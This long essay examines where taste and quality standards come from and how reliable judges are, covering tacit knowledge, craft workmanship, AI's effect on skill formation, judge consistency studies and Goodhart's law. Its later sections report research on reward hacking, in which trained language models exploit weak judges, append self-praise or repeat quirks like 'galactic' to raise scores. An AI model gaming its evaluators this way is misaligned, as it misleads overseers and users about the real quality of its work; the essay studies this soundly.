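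Much of this could have been written down, and some of it already had been. A book by the Moscow group, published in English in 1985, mentioned pork fat and included a diagram of a crystal on a short thread. But a reader could easily take the diagram for a simplified sketch, and the Glasgow group had been using a different grease. The book hadn't conveyed how much these details mattered. No one could put the right amount of lard into words, either. After a slightly disappointing run, one of the experimenters told Collins that the band of grease had looked a little thin.

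The visits also convinced the team, after a few days in Moscow, that the result was real, though they had never seen it. The wrong crystal didn't change their minds. Collins remarks that a similar sequence of events would almost be enough to discredit a paranormal claim. The team's trust is an example of Polanyi's acceptance of authority, and it has an obvious danger, because a team that trusted a mistaken master would have persevered too. Personal contact may not have been strictly necessary, since an Australian group briefly reported its own replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire.

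### Which tacit knowledge could someone write down?

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins later sorted tacit knowledge by what keeps it tacit. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but don't, because they are keeping a secret, don't realise what the reader needs to hear, or haven't noticed that they do it. The short thread is an example. Any particular piece of relational tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody could write down all of it at once.

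Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. It can be written down in principle, but people can't use the written version. For example, scientists can describe how to ride a bicycle, and engineers can build a machine that uses the description, but people can't follow it fast enough to stay upright. Collins observed that on an asteroid with very little gravity, a bicycle would topple so slowly that a rider could steer by the written rule.

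Collective tacit knowledge is what people have only by belonging to a society, such as knowing how to cycle through a particular city's traffic, where a driver's glance may mean "go" or "don't go". Collins thought nobody knew how to write this knowledge down or build a machine that could acquire it. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book, reports his image of individuals as parasites feeding on knowledge that society holds. Taber gives the craft knowledge that passes between laboratories as an example of collective tacit knowledge. The sapphire case fits badly, because Collins had earlier found that nothing of the deepest, language-like kind passed between Moscow and Glasgow, since both groups were already physicists.

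An editor's taste probably contains all three. She could tell her junior readers that she distrusts dream sequences, if it occurred to her. Her ear for rhythm may be somatic. Her sense that an opening is stale is collective, because it depends on what everyone else has been printing lately, and even a perfect description would soon be out of date.

The collective part is the best candidate for something no machine could learn, but language models have weakened the case. In the sapphire paper, Collins gave the ability to speak well-formed phrases as an example of what people can pass on "only through apprenticeship and unconscious emulation". Language models now produce such phrases after training on text. A defender can call that training a kind of emulation, which preserves Collins's claim but concedes that machines can learn this way too. Or he can say that fluent phrasing was never the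 difficult part of belonging to a society, but then he has to explain what was.

### Regular work by hand and by jig

Craftspeople who call their standard consistent usually mean that the fortieth chair leg matches the first, which they can demonstrate. David Pye, a fine turner and carver who taught furniture design at the Royal College of Art in London, explained how this happens in *The nature and art of workmanship* (1968). In the workmanship of risk, he wrote, "the quality of the result is continually at risk during the process of making" (quoted in Mortise & Tenon Magazine's *A Slice of Pye*). In the workmanship of certainty, the maker settles the quality before producing anything for sale. Handwriting is an example of the first and printing of the second. Joshua Klein's *The Risk is to the Object Itself* picks out the example of the typewriter, which falls in between because a careless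 typist can ruin the page in many ways but can't make an N look like a U.

Pye separated the workmanship of risk from the workmanship of certainty by asking whether the result is "predetermined and unalterable once production begins", not whether the tools are old or new. Craftsmen have always used rulers, templates and jigs (devices that hold the work or guide the tool), and the workmanship of risk has hardly ever existed in a pure form, as Pye says in a passage Klein quotes in *There is Much More in Workmanship than Not Spoiling the Job*.

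A jig achieves regularity by removing choices. Its maker used judgement in building it, but it then guides every cut along the same path, even where the grain calls for a different one. If the maker set it 2 millimetres out, all forty legs are 2 millimetres out. A joiner sawing freehand has to produce the regularity again each time, watching the saw against the line and correcting small errors before they grow. The legs he makes vary slightly, but he can respond to a knot. The magazine's score sheet worked like a jig, while the editor judging by eye was practising the workmanship of risk.

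This Public Address' *David Pye* reproduces a 1976 interview in which Pye pointed to the railings round the Albert Memorial in London. They look cast, but smiths forged them by hand and made every scroll match the next. Pye thought ironwork generally became more lifeless as it became more regular, so he didn't regard sameness as a merit in itself.

His account makes the craftsman's claim to consistency believable, up to a point. A joiner can match leg after leg because he has a line to saw to and a finished leg to compare against. An editor reading her hundredth story has no such guide, and however skilled she is at applying her standard, it may have shifted since the first story.

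### How an apprentice acquires a standard, and how it drifts

Apprenticeship begins with exposure. The Glasgow physicists watched Checkhov, much as an assistant editor reads accepted stories alongside rejected ones. Apprentices then imitate the master, often without understanding, as when the physicists took to wiping thread behind their ears. Correction comes next. Checkhov would say that a certain change would make things worse, and when the physicists made it, things got worse. In the last stage, apprentices become independent, which is tested by a new case with the master absent. The Glasgow physicist passed this test at Stanford.

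Ryle had a similar process in mind when he distinguished training from drill. Drill makes a recruit repeat the same motions until he can do them without thinking. Training uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgement, so that eventually he corrects himself.

Each stage can go wrong. Imitators can copy a habit that worked only for the master. In Glasgow some people's skin was too dry to grease a thread, and the laboratory notebooks recorded a switch from "George-grease back to Fred-grease". The physicists could discover this because they could tell from the crystal's ringing whether a change had worked. An assistant editor has only the editor's corrections to go by, so she can't easily tell whether she is learning what is good or what the editor likes. Gordon Lish's writers were in the same position.

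Standards also drift when a craft is passed on only from person to person, because each generation copies the last. The same thing happens when a joiner marks each chair leg from the one before. If each copy adds an independent error of typically 0.2 millimetres, the leg will typically be about 1 millimetre off after 25 copies, because random errors grow with the square root of the number of copies (0.2 × √25 = 1). If he marks every leg from the first, the typical error stays at 0.2 millimetres.

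Surviving work can be the first step in passing on a craft standard. Pye said that some chairs made by an unknown villager in the 1700s had started him on furniture, and through him they influenced the many students he taught. Pye and the villager had no contact, spoken or written, so this is a counterexample to the idea that a craft standard must pass directly from person to person. However, a chair can show what to aim for without showing how to achieve it.

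AI is now changing apprenticeship in programming. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, found that in 12 of 13 accounts they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and architecture. That might be a gain, since the remaining questions are closer to matters of taste, but Collins's work on laboratories suggests a loss as well. Beginners often don't know what to ask, and a senior developer who comes over to answer a dull question about syntax may notice the real problem.

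*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, describes some experienced developers turning their tacit knowledge into written context and standards to guide AI agents. Whatever they manage to write down was relational tacit knowledge, the kind that can be put into words.

### Does taste decay when AI does the work?

In *But where does taste come from?* (August 2026), the programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber argues that people who hope to live by their taste while AI does the making have misunderstood where taste comes from. She says it comes from doing the work. A maker tries something that sounds interesting and finds she dislikes it, or has a lucky accident, or works around a weakness until the workaround becomes her style. Lemmer-Webber also claims that using generative AI makes people "nose-blind" to its faults, which weakens the taste they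 already have.

People like Steve Jobs and the record producer Rick Rubin, whom she treats as non-practitioners famous for their taste, are the obvious counterexamples. She replies that they were choosing among practitioners who had exceptional taste themselves, whereas someone directing a language model is choosing among averages. This explains why their results were good, but not how two men who didn't do the work came to choose so well.

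Rowe, in *Creation is trivial. Evaluation is not*, takes the opposite view, that taste is separate from execution and grows through exposure to good and bad examples and reflection on them. Stanley and Williamson's example of a ski instructor who knows how to perform a stunt she can't do herself supports him. Pye agrees with Lemmer-Webber. He thought a maker should turn out plenty of work, "so that you can make a lot of mistakes and learn from them". *What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (2026), by a group of designers and teachers, also takes this side and says that their own judgement formed slowly through the friction of making. All of these people are reporting experience, and none of them compared makers with people who studied examples just as devotedly without making anything.

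Experiments have tested a related question, whether people who learn with AI can do the task without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. According to a summary published by the AI company Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on debugging questions. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gap in quiz scores was 0.74 standard deviations, but with so few people a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

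The developers without AI also ran into more errors, and The Decoder reports that this apparently helped them understand the library. Pye would have predicted that benefit, but it is an interpretation of the result, because the researchers did not assign anyone to make mistakes.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports a much larger set of randomised trials, with 1,222 participants and tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but once it was removed they did worse than people who had never had it and were more likely to give up. If patience was the main thing Glasgow learned from Checkhov, the loss of persistence may matter more to a craft than the drop in performance.

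Other trials had different results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI, and then tested them unaided. Students who had used AI scored higher immediately afterwards and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gains lasted for those who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. In an earlier trial by Fan and colleagues with 117 university students, ChatGPT improved essays more than other kinds of support did, but *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) reports no significant difference in what the students learned.

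The design of the tool matters too. *The generative paradox* (2026) recounts a school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI improved students' performance during practice but lowered their later unaided scores. A tutor with guardrails that teachers had helped design largely avoided the loss. The paper uses the term "generative substitution" for cases in which AI takes over the work through which a capability develops. Handing over transcription or routine calculation may do no harm.

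The outcome may depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review from May, calls this a strong candidate explanation that is not yet established, because none of the studies it covered had randomised how people divided the work with the AI, and weaker students may simply delegate more. The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle study in which people who had chosen to ask for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, against 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. It also applies to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice records were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the rosters of elite contests.

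None of these experiments measured taste. A quiz on a programming library has right answers, and debugging is perhaps the closest any of them came to testing whether people can tell good work from bad. Two studies of creative work found a loss of confidence, which can happen without a person's taste getting worse. In *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026), people who designed with AI came to rate their general creative ability lower, relative to a comparison group. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed trained writers who had preferred AI prose in blind comparisons and found that their aesthetic confidence was shaken.

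To test Lemmer-Webber's first claim directly, researchers could randomly assign beginners in a craft to spend several months making things themselves, directing an AI that makes them, or only studying and discussing finished work. Afterwards, all three groups would choose between pairs of unfamiliar pieces, as would experienced practitioners who didn't know which group was which. The beginners who made things themselves should agree with the practitioners most often if she is right, but those who only studied and discussed finished work should do about as well if Rowe is right.

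Her evidence for the second claim is one blogger, whose essay on taste struck many readers as machine-written. The blogger admitted having read model output every day for a year, until its cadence had become "part of my mental archive". But the blogger had already sensed that the posts were getting worse, and was appalled on rereading the essay after a friend's warning. Someone who was really nose-blind to that cadence would have noticed nothing until they got away from it, so the blogger's judgement had drifted less than their prose.

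## How consistent are expert judges?

An editor whose standard had shifted between her first story and her hundredth would probably never find out, because she seldom reads the same story twice without recognising it. Researchers can test for such shifts by having experts unknowingly judge the same work twice, and they have done this with some experts. Agreement with oneself, agreement with other judges and responsiveness to the work itself need separate tests, because a judge may have the first without the other two. For example, a wine critic who always prefers the more expensive bottle would rank two bottles the same way every time, but swapping their price tags would reverse her ranking.

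### The same wine three times

Wine competitions offer a direct test of whether experts agree with themselves. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) analysed four years of results from one competition, which tested 65 to 70 judges a year. Each panel of four judges tasted a flight of 30 wines, unaware that three of the samples came from the same bottle. About 10% of judges kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave it anything from a bronze to a gold. The other 80% varied over a narrower range.

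This was a hard test. All three scores had to fall in the same group, and a very small change in score can move a wine near the border between silver and gold from one medal to the other. The judges were also tired. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that the competition, the California State Fair, could ask judges for 150 or more tastings a day and planned to cut this to as few as 75. The results therefore show how experts perform under competition conditions, and they might do better with fewer wines and more time. Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked than about those they liked. The competition's chief judge meant to use the data "to weed out" people who failed the test year after year. Regulated tasting panels, such as those that grade olive oil, also screen their tasters.

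### Two committees for one paper

Conferences test whether separate groups of reviewers agree, rather than retesting the same reviewer, because she would recognise a paper she had already read. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, reanalysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

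| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The last two rows differ mostly because the acceptance rate was low, not because reviewers recognise bad papers much better than good ones. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of these papers on average. If they had decided at random, each would have rejected 77.3% of the papers the other accepted and accepted 22.7% of the papers the other rejected. The actual figures were both about a third lower.

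The evidence is better at the top of the range. In 2021, one committee of each pair picked 29 papers in all for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, and they agreed on only three. Random picks at that rate would have agreed on about one. Beygelzimer and colleagues caution that the committees also considered how widely a paper would appeal. Still, this should worry the magazine editor, who takes six stories out of two hundred, or 3%, almost exactly the rate at which the committees made these picks.

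Some of the disagreement was milder than it looks. The organisers asked the chairs of the disputed papers to explain the split decisions. In 48% of answers, the chairs called the paper borderline. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a flawed proof or a closely related earlier paper that the other had missed, which has little to do with taste. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. In a companion survey, co-authors who ranked their own joint papers disagreed about a third of the time.

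More agreement isn't always better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They add that it may be better for reviewers' mistakes to vary, since otherwise reviewers would wrongly reject the same kind of paper every time. They also compared the 2014 scores with each paper's citation count seven years later. The correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, among accepted papers and 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the result fits Hodgson's remark about dislikes.

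### Noise or private taste?

When two reviewers disagree, each may have a settled opinion, or each may have scored the paper partly by chance. Cortes and Lawrence modelled the score that reviewer j gives paper i as

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij,

where f is what all reviewers see in the paper, b is how generous that reviewer is in general, and ε is everything else. They found that f and ε varied about equally (variances of 1.28 and 1.27), and concluded that half of a typical score, after correcting for generosity, is subjective. But nobody scored the same paper twice without remembering it, so ε combines opinions the reviewer would repeat with ones she wouldn't.

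Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, explains how to separate them. Every judge rates every item at least twice. If most judges rate a face highly, that is shared taste. If Anne repeatedly rates Mary's face higher than other people do, that is Anne's private taste. Whatever she doesn't repeat is noise. His "beholder index" is the private share of the stable part:

b = V_private / (V_private + V_shared),

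where V stands for variance. The repeat ratings are essential. Suppose that two judges' ratings correlate at only 0.4. This looks like weak agreement, but if each judge's ratings also correlate at only 0.4 with her own ratings from last week, the judges agree with each other as well as they agree with themselves, and all their stable taste is shared.

In three experiments on facial attractiveness, Hönekopp found that private taste mattered about as much as shared taste. The balance depends on what people are judging. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of unfamiliar faces for gender correlated at 0.87 with their own repeat ratings and 0.79 with other people's. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, 19% of the variance in beauty ratings of a large set of images was shared taste, 59% was repeatable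 personal taste and 22% was unrepeatable.

People disagree more about art than about faces. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* puts the share of taste that is private, rather than common to different people, at 75% for abstract paintings and 40% for faces. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) found high agreement about faces and landscapes and much less about paintings and architecture. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), the pattern was the same when people pressed keys rapidly to keep a picture on the screen, so it wasn't peculiar to rating scales. People were about equally consistent with themselves in every category, which means they disagreed about paintings because their stable preferences differed.

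These studies mostly tested ordinary viewers, so they can't establish how much taste trained critics share. *Warm, lively, rough?* also acknowledges that the beholder index usually comes without a margin of error. But the studies do show that two people can each be consistent in their taste while consistently disagreeing with each other. An editor could therefore defend her own consistency without claiming that any colleague would pick the same six stories. Hume couldn't use this defence as easily, because his standard was the joint verdict of true judges.

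### Agreement above a threshold of competence

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, June 2026), 28 freelance professionals, such as designers and video editors, compared work by AI models in five fields, including advertising images and web landing pages. The work in each field came from four models, and the evaluators didn't know which model had made which piece. They judged early ideas, then mock-ups, then near-finished work.

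When the work had plain faults, such as illegible text, the professionals largely agreed. Once the work was technically competent, their rankings increasingly reflected individual preference. They also agreed more about whether an output followed the request than about its visual appeal. Hopkins and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the judges give the same ranking. For landing pages, agreement fell from 0.484 at the ideas stage to 0.293 for mock-ups, then rose slightly to 0.333 for near-finished pages, by which time all four models were producing acceptable work. For advertising images, it rose from 0.345 to 0.549, because the later stages depended more on things that can be checked, such as typography and contrast.

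The study had about five evaluators per field, and five people ranking at random would produce an average W of 0.2, so 0.293 is very little agreement. Hopkins and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in taste rather than measurement error, but they describe no repeat rankings, which Hönekopp's method would need to tell the two apart. Agreement would also fall if the works had become closer in quality, because a small random error could then reverse their order. The same explanation may apply to the papers NeurIPS picked for special mention.

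### What averaging can do

If judges are noisy, a competition can use more of them. Suppose that any two judges' ratings correlate at r, and compare one panel of n judges with another panel of the same size. With ratings on a common scale of variance 1, each panel's total has a variance of n + n(n − 1)r, and the two totals have a covariance of n²r. Dividing the second by the first gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the panel's average:

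R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the ratings of ten judges correlate with each other at 0.3, the reliability of their average rating is R = 3/3.7, or about 0.81. A second panel of ten would produce a similar ranking, even though any two judges would often disagree.

Cortes and Lawrence calculated from their model that two single reviewers' scores should correlate at 0.50. They mistakenly thought this was consistent with the 0.55 they observed between the committees, whose scores were each an average over at least three reviewers. For averages of three, the formula gives 0.75. The committees therefore agreed less than the model implies, perhaps because reviewers on the same committee influenced one another.

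Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique (1982) relies on averaging judges' ratings. She defined a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. People who know the field rate a set of works, such as children's collages, against one another. They see the works in random order, don't confer, and are given no definition of creativity. The panels' reliabilities usually exceed 0.7, but averaging can produce figures that high even when individual judges agree weakly. A panel of twenty reaches 0.8 if its members correlate at only 0.17. The reliabilities therefore don't prove, as people often claim, that experts know creativity when they see it. Hönekopp makes the same complaint about research on faces, where 80 judges who correlate at 0.10 would yield a reliability of 0.90.

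Averaging judges' scores removes each judge's own taste along with the noise. Govindan Rangarajan made this complaint about training on human feedback. Averaging suits a wine competition better than a magazine whose readers buy it for one editor's taste.

### A model of the judge

Another way to remove noise is to replace the judge with a simple model of her judgements, a method psychologists call judgemental bootstrapping. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using scores on a personality test. For each clinician he fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to that clinician's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. The models' average correlation with the true diagnoses was 0.31, slightly better than the clinicians' 0.28. Robyn Dawes found something similar with a university admissions committee.

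It can work because a formula gives the same answer every time. Write a judge's rating as y = s + e, where s is her stable opinion and e is noise unrelated to anything else. If her repeat ratings correlate at 0.6, then s accounts for 60% of the variance in y. Her validity, meaning the correlation of her ratings with the outcome she is trying to predict, is

corr(y, outcome) = √0.6 × corr(s, outcome).

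A model that captured all of s and none of e would therefore have a validity about 1.29 times the judge's (1/√0.6). If her validity were 0.40, the model's would be about 0.52.

Real models capture only part of the judge's stable opinion, s. If the part they miss is as useful as the part they capture, a model beats this judge only when its correlation with s is above √0.6, or about 0.77. A model could plausibly reach that level for a clinician who works from a fixed list of test scores. Reaching it for an editor is harder, because someone with taste must first turn the story into numbers.

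Dawes later found that adding up the relevant measures with equal weights predicted outcomes at least as well as the models of the judges did. So some of the models' success came from using a sensible list of measures and adding them up, and the judges' weighting contributed little. All these comparisons need an outcome outside the judge's opinion, such as a diagnosis or a student's later performance. Short stories have no such outcome, so if a model disagreed with the editor, there would be no way to tell whether it had removed her inconsistency or missed something she saw. The model would also apply her settled prejudices to every story.

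### Sights, crowds and labels

Judges may also respond to the wrong thing. In *Sight over Sound in the Judgment of Music Performance* (2013), Chia-Jung Tsay played people short clips of the three finalists in classical music competitions and asked them to pick the actual winner. Most had said that sound mattered most. But both novices and professional musicians were right about half the time from silent video, and from sound alone they did no better than the one in three expected from guessing.

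This suggests that the original juries were influenced by what they saw. But finalists in a major competition all play superbly, and a few seconds of sound may not be enough to separate them. Samuel Mehr and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2018 but argued that it was hard to interpret. A performer's gestures might also reasonably count as part of a performance, though a judge who insists she is judging only the sound can't use that defence.

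Other people's choices also influence judgements. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) set up a website where more than 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw nothing about others' choices. The rest were divided among eight "worlds", each showing its own download counts. When visitors could see the counts, popular songs became more popular, but different songs became popular in different worlds. The song "Lockdown" came 26th among visitors who chose independently, first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. These visitors were mostly young listeners rather than critics, but an editor who has heard that three rival magazines want a story is in much the same position.

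The obvious remedy is to hide everything except the work from the judge. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Contra Everyone On Taste*, Scott Alexander recalls being disappointed to learn how restaurant critics work. He had imagined a blindfolded critic tasting dishes from dozens of restaurants, with some repeated to check whether her ratings were consistent. Hodgson's judges were tested in roughly this way. Such a critic could discover that a local family restaurant serves a better steak than the famous steakhouse. A critic who enjoys the room and chats with the chef is likely to repeat what everyone already thinks.

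Alexander applies the argument to art. A visitor is awed by a Renaissance-style statue, then reads on its placard that someone in Ohio mass-produced it around 1995 for rich dentists. If she then feels contempt, and the curator tells her the placard was a prank and the statue is by Michelangelo, it is hard to see what she has been responding to. Readers who learn that a machine wrote a story they liked face a similar question. Alexander thinks anyone who believes in art's power to move people should want to know how much of that power is in the object, much as a doctor wants to separate a drug's effect from the placebo effect.

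Alexander quotes the game designer Frank Lantz, who had answered an earlier version of this argument. Lantz holds that a work's meaning is "inextricably linked to its context", including the works that came before it and the conversation it joins. He argues that a small picture file without this context is only one aspect of the work, so a blind test of picture files doesn't measure taste in art. Alexander replies that joining a conversation and delighting the senses are different achievements, and that using one word for both lets people credit a work with the second when it has achieved only the first. For example, a diner who complains about a horrible meal doesn't have to accept the defence that it was a comment on a famous dinner of 1974.

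Lantz is right that some context belongs to the work. A reviewer can't tell whether a theorem is new without knowing the earlier theorems, and a reader can't judge a parody without knowing its target. But not all context is relevant. Few people would defend a verdict that changed with the work's price or the fame of the author's employer. A blind test can hide such details while keeping the context that judges need. NeurIPS removes authors' names but expects reviewers to know the literature, and an editor could do something similar by having an assistant remove the cover letters.

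Some evidence suggests that reviewers judge papers better when they can't see the authors' names. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) describes a comparison of 1,051 articles from 28 economics journals. Journals that showed reviewers the names were more likely to accept papers that later had little impact. The comparison controlled for journal quality, but the journals chose their own policies, so some other difference between them may explain the result.

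## What happens when quality is turned into a score and optimised?

Hiding authors' names and averaging several readers' scores would make a magazine's scoring fairer and less noisy. The scores would still contain errors, and those errors matter much more once people look for the highest score. Goodhart's law, named for a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, covers cases that work quite differently from one another. A little arithmetic helps to tell them apart.

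### Picking the highest score

Suppose a hundred stories come from writers who don't know about the score sheet. Each story's score is its quality plus an unrelated error, S = Q + E, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the owner could see quality directly and picked the best story, its quality would average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean.

The owner can only see scores, which spread √2 times as widely as quality, so the top score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Since quality and error vary equally, on average half of a high score is quality and half is luck, so the winner's expected quality is about 1.77. The owner gets a very good story, but not usually the best one, and its score is on average twice its quality.

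Nobody cheated in this example, and choosing from a bigger pile still helps. With 10,000 stories, the winner's expected quality rises to about 2.72. But this depends on the scoring errors being mild. Suppose one story in 1,000 has a quirk that earns it full marks whatever its quality. A pile of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing such a story. A pile of 10,000 almost certainly contains one, and then the top-scoring story is only of average quality.

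### Improving only what counts

Writers who know what the scoring sheet measures can change how they work. Suppose a writer has ten hours for a story. She spends m hours on things the sheet measures, such as the opening and the adverbs, and u hours on everything else. Her score is m, and the story's quality is √(m·u), so the story is worthless if either m or u is zero.

| Hours on measured aspects | Hours on the rest | Score | Quality |
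|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

For the first five hours, score and quality rise together, so an owner who checked the score sheet during that period would find it an excellent guide to quality. After that, every extra point makes the story worse. The score in this example contains no random error, so averaging more readers' score sheets wouldn't help.

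The damage depends on the formula. If quality were m + u, the writer could spend all ten hours on the measured part and lose nothing. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled a machine with limited resources whose objective leaves out some of the things its user values. They proved when endlessly optimising that objective drives the user's overall benefit arbitrarily low. They also showed that the user can do better by updating the objective as the machine runs.

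### Scores that rise while quality falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. They let one large reward model play the part of the human judge, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then optimised against the small ones. The large model's score rose at first, peaked, and then fell while the small models' scores kept climbing. When they took the best of n answers, the large model's score followed a curve of the form

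R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the answers have moved from what the original model would have written. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, this peaks at d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10. Larger reward models held up better. Both judges were machines, so the result concerns a stand-in that drifts away from a known standard, and the standard itself was never the target.

The same curve now appears when developers train models on rubrics. Each criterion has a weight, an LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 0.7. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics this way. Every 20 steps, they graded its answers to a separate set of medical questions with both the judge used in training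 and a stronger judge that cost about twenty times as much. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed difference between the two judges' standards can't explain why one curve falls while the other rises, because it would shift every score by the same amount. They concede that the stronger judge's errors might change as the answers do.

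### Winning on the rubric and losing overall

A model can earn undeserved credit by fooling the judge or by satisfying a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the same answers against the same criteria.

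With the weak judge, all three panel members rejected a growing share of the criteria that the judge said the model had just learned to satisfy. This share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Both judges made much the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. They accepted half of a two-part requirement, gave credit for something the answer never stated, or accepted an answer that only addressed the right general topic.

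With the fooling largely prevented, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three judges to compare medical answers from before and after training under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without one. On seven-point scales, the trained model had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

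The rubrics' weighting may explain the decline. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to criteria about avoiding faults. Listing what a medical answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. Training raised the model's success on the criteria for content from 27.6% to 42.5% and slightly lowered its success on the criteria about faults. This matches the earlier example of the writer with ten hours, but the evidence is only a correlation, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't rebalance the rubrics to see whether the decline went away.

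In this experiment, a holistic judgement caught what the itemised one missed. But the holistic judges were language models too, and their task was much easier because nobody had optimised the answers for their judgements. The experiment therefore supports keeping a second judge out of training, but doesn't establish that holistic judgement would have remained reliable if it had been the training target.

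### Stories written for a reward model

A checklist seems poorly suited to judging fiction, so developers often use a reward model instead, which means nobody has to put the standard into words. Optimising for the reward model's score can still go badly wrong.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an Alibaba model to write, mostly in Chinese. The version trained with an ordinary reward model learned to append passages explaining how well it had met the request. Its responses had an average length of 1,872, including 417 of this self-praise. Another version was trained with a judge that compares two pieces, writes a critique and then scores both. Its responses averaged 1,292, including 58 of self-praise. The first version also lapsed into gibberish, yet it earned 8.87 on a public writing benchmark, the highest score of any model they tested. On their own test, whose scores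 tracked human ratings closely, it scored 2.83 and the other version scored 3.84.

The judge that gave better results was worse at predicting people's choices. On pairs of creative pieces, the ordinary reward model picked the one people preferred 64.7% of the time, and the comparing judge only 57.5%. So a model can predict preferences relatively well and still be a poor training target, because its accuracy comes from ordinary writing and training moves towards writing that nobody had rated. However, Jia and colleagues changed the training algorithm along with the judge, so the judge may not account for all of the improvement. When people compared a different pair of models trained in these two ways, they preferred the one trained with the comparing judge in 28 cases and the other in 18, with 120 ties, a difference that chance could easily produce.

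In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a reward model trained on people's choices between English stories to train another model for 200 steps. By the end, almost all of the second model's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Training sampled 512 stories at each step, or 102,400 in all, so even a quirk found in one story per thousand would have appeared about a hundred times, and training could have reinforced it.

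Baldo and colleagues trained another model to reply to counselling patients, using psychologists' preferences, and about 60% of its replies came to start with "Okay". The fault is the repetition rather than any single reply or story set in space, so a reward model that scores each piece separately can't detect it. An editor reading two hundred submissions in a row would notice the repetition by the tenth story about a galactic empire. Baldo and colleagues also gave the reward model the earlier replies in each counselling conversation, but quality still declined while the reward model's scores rose.

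### Images and average taste

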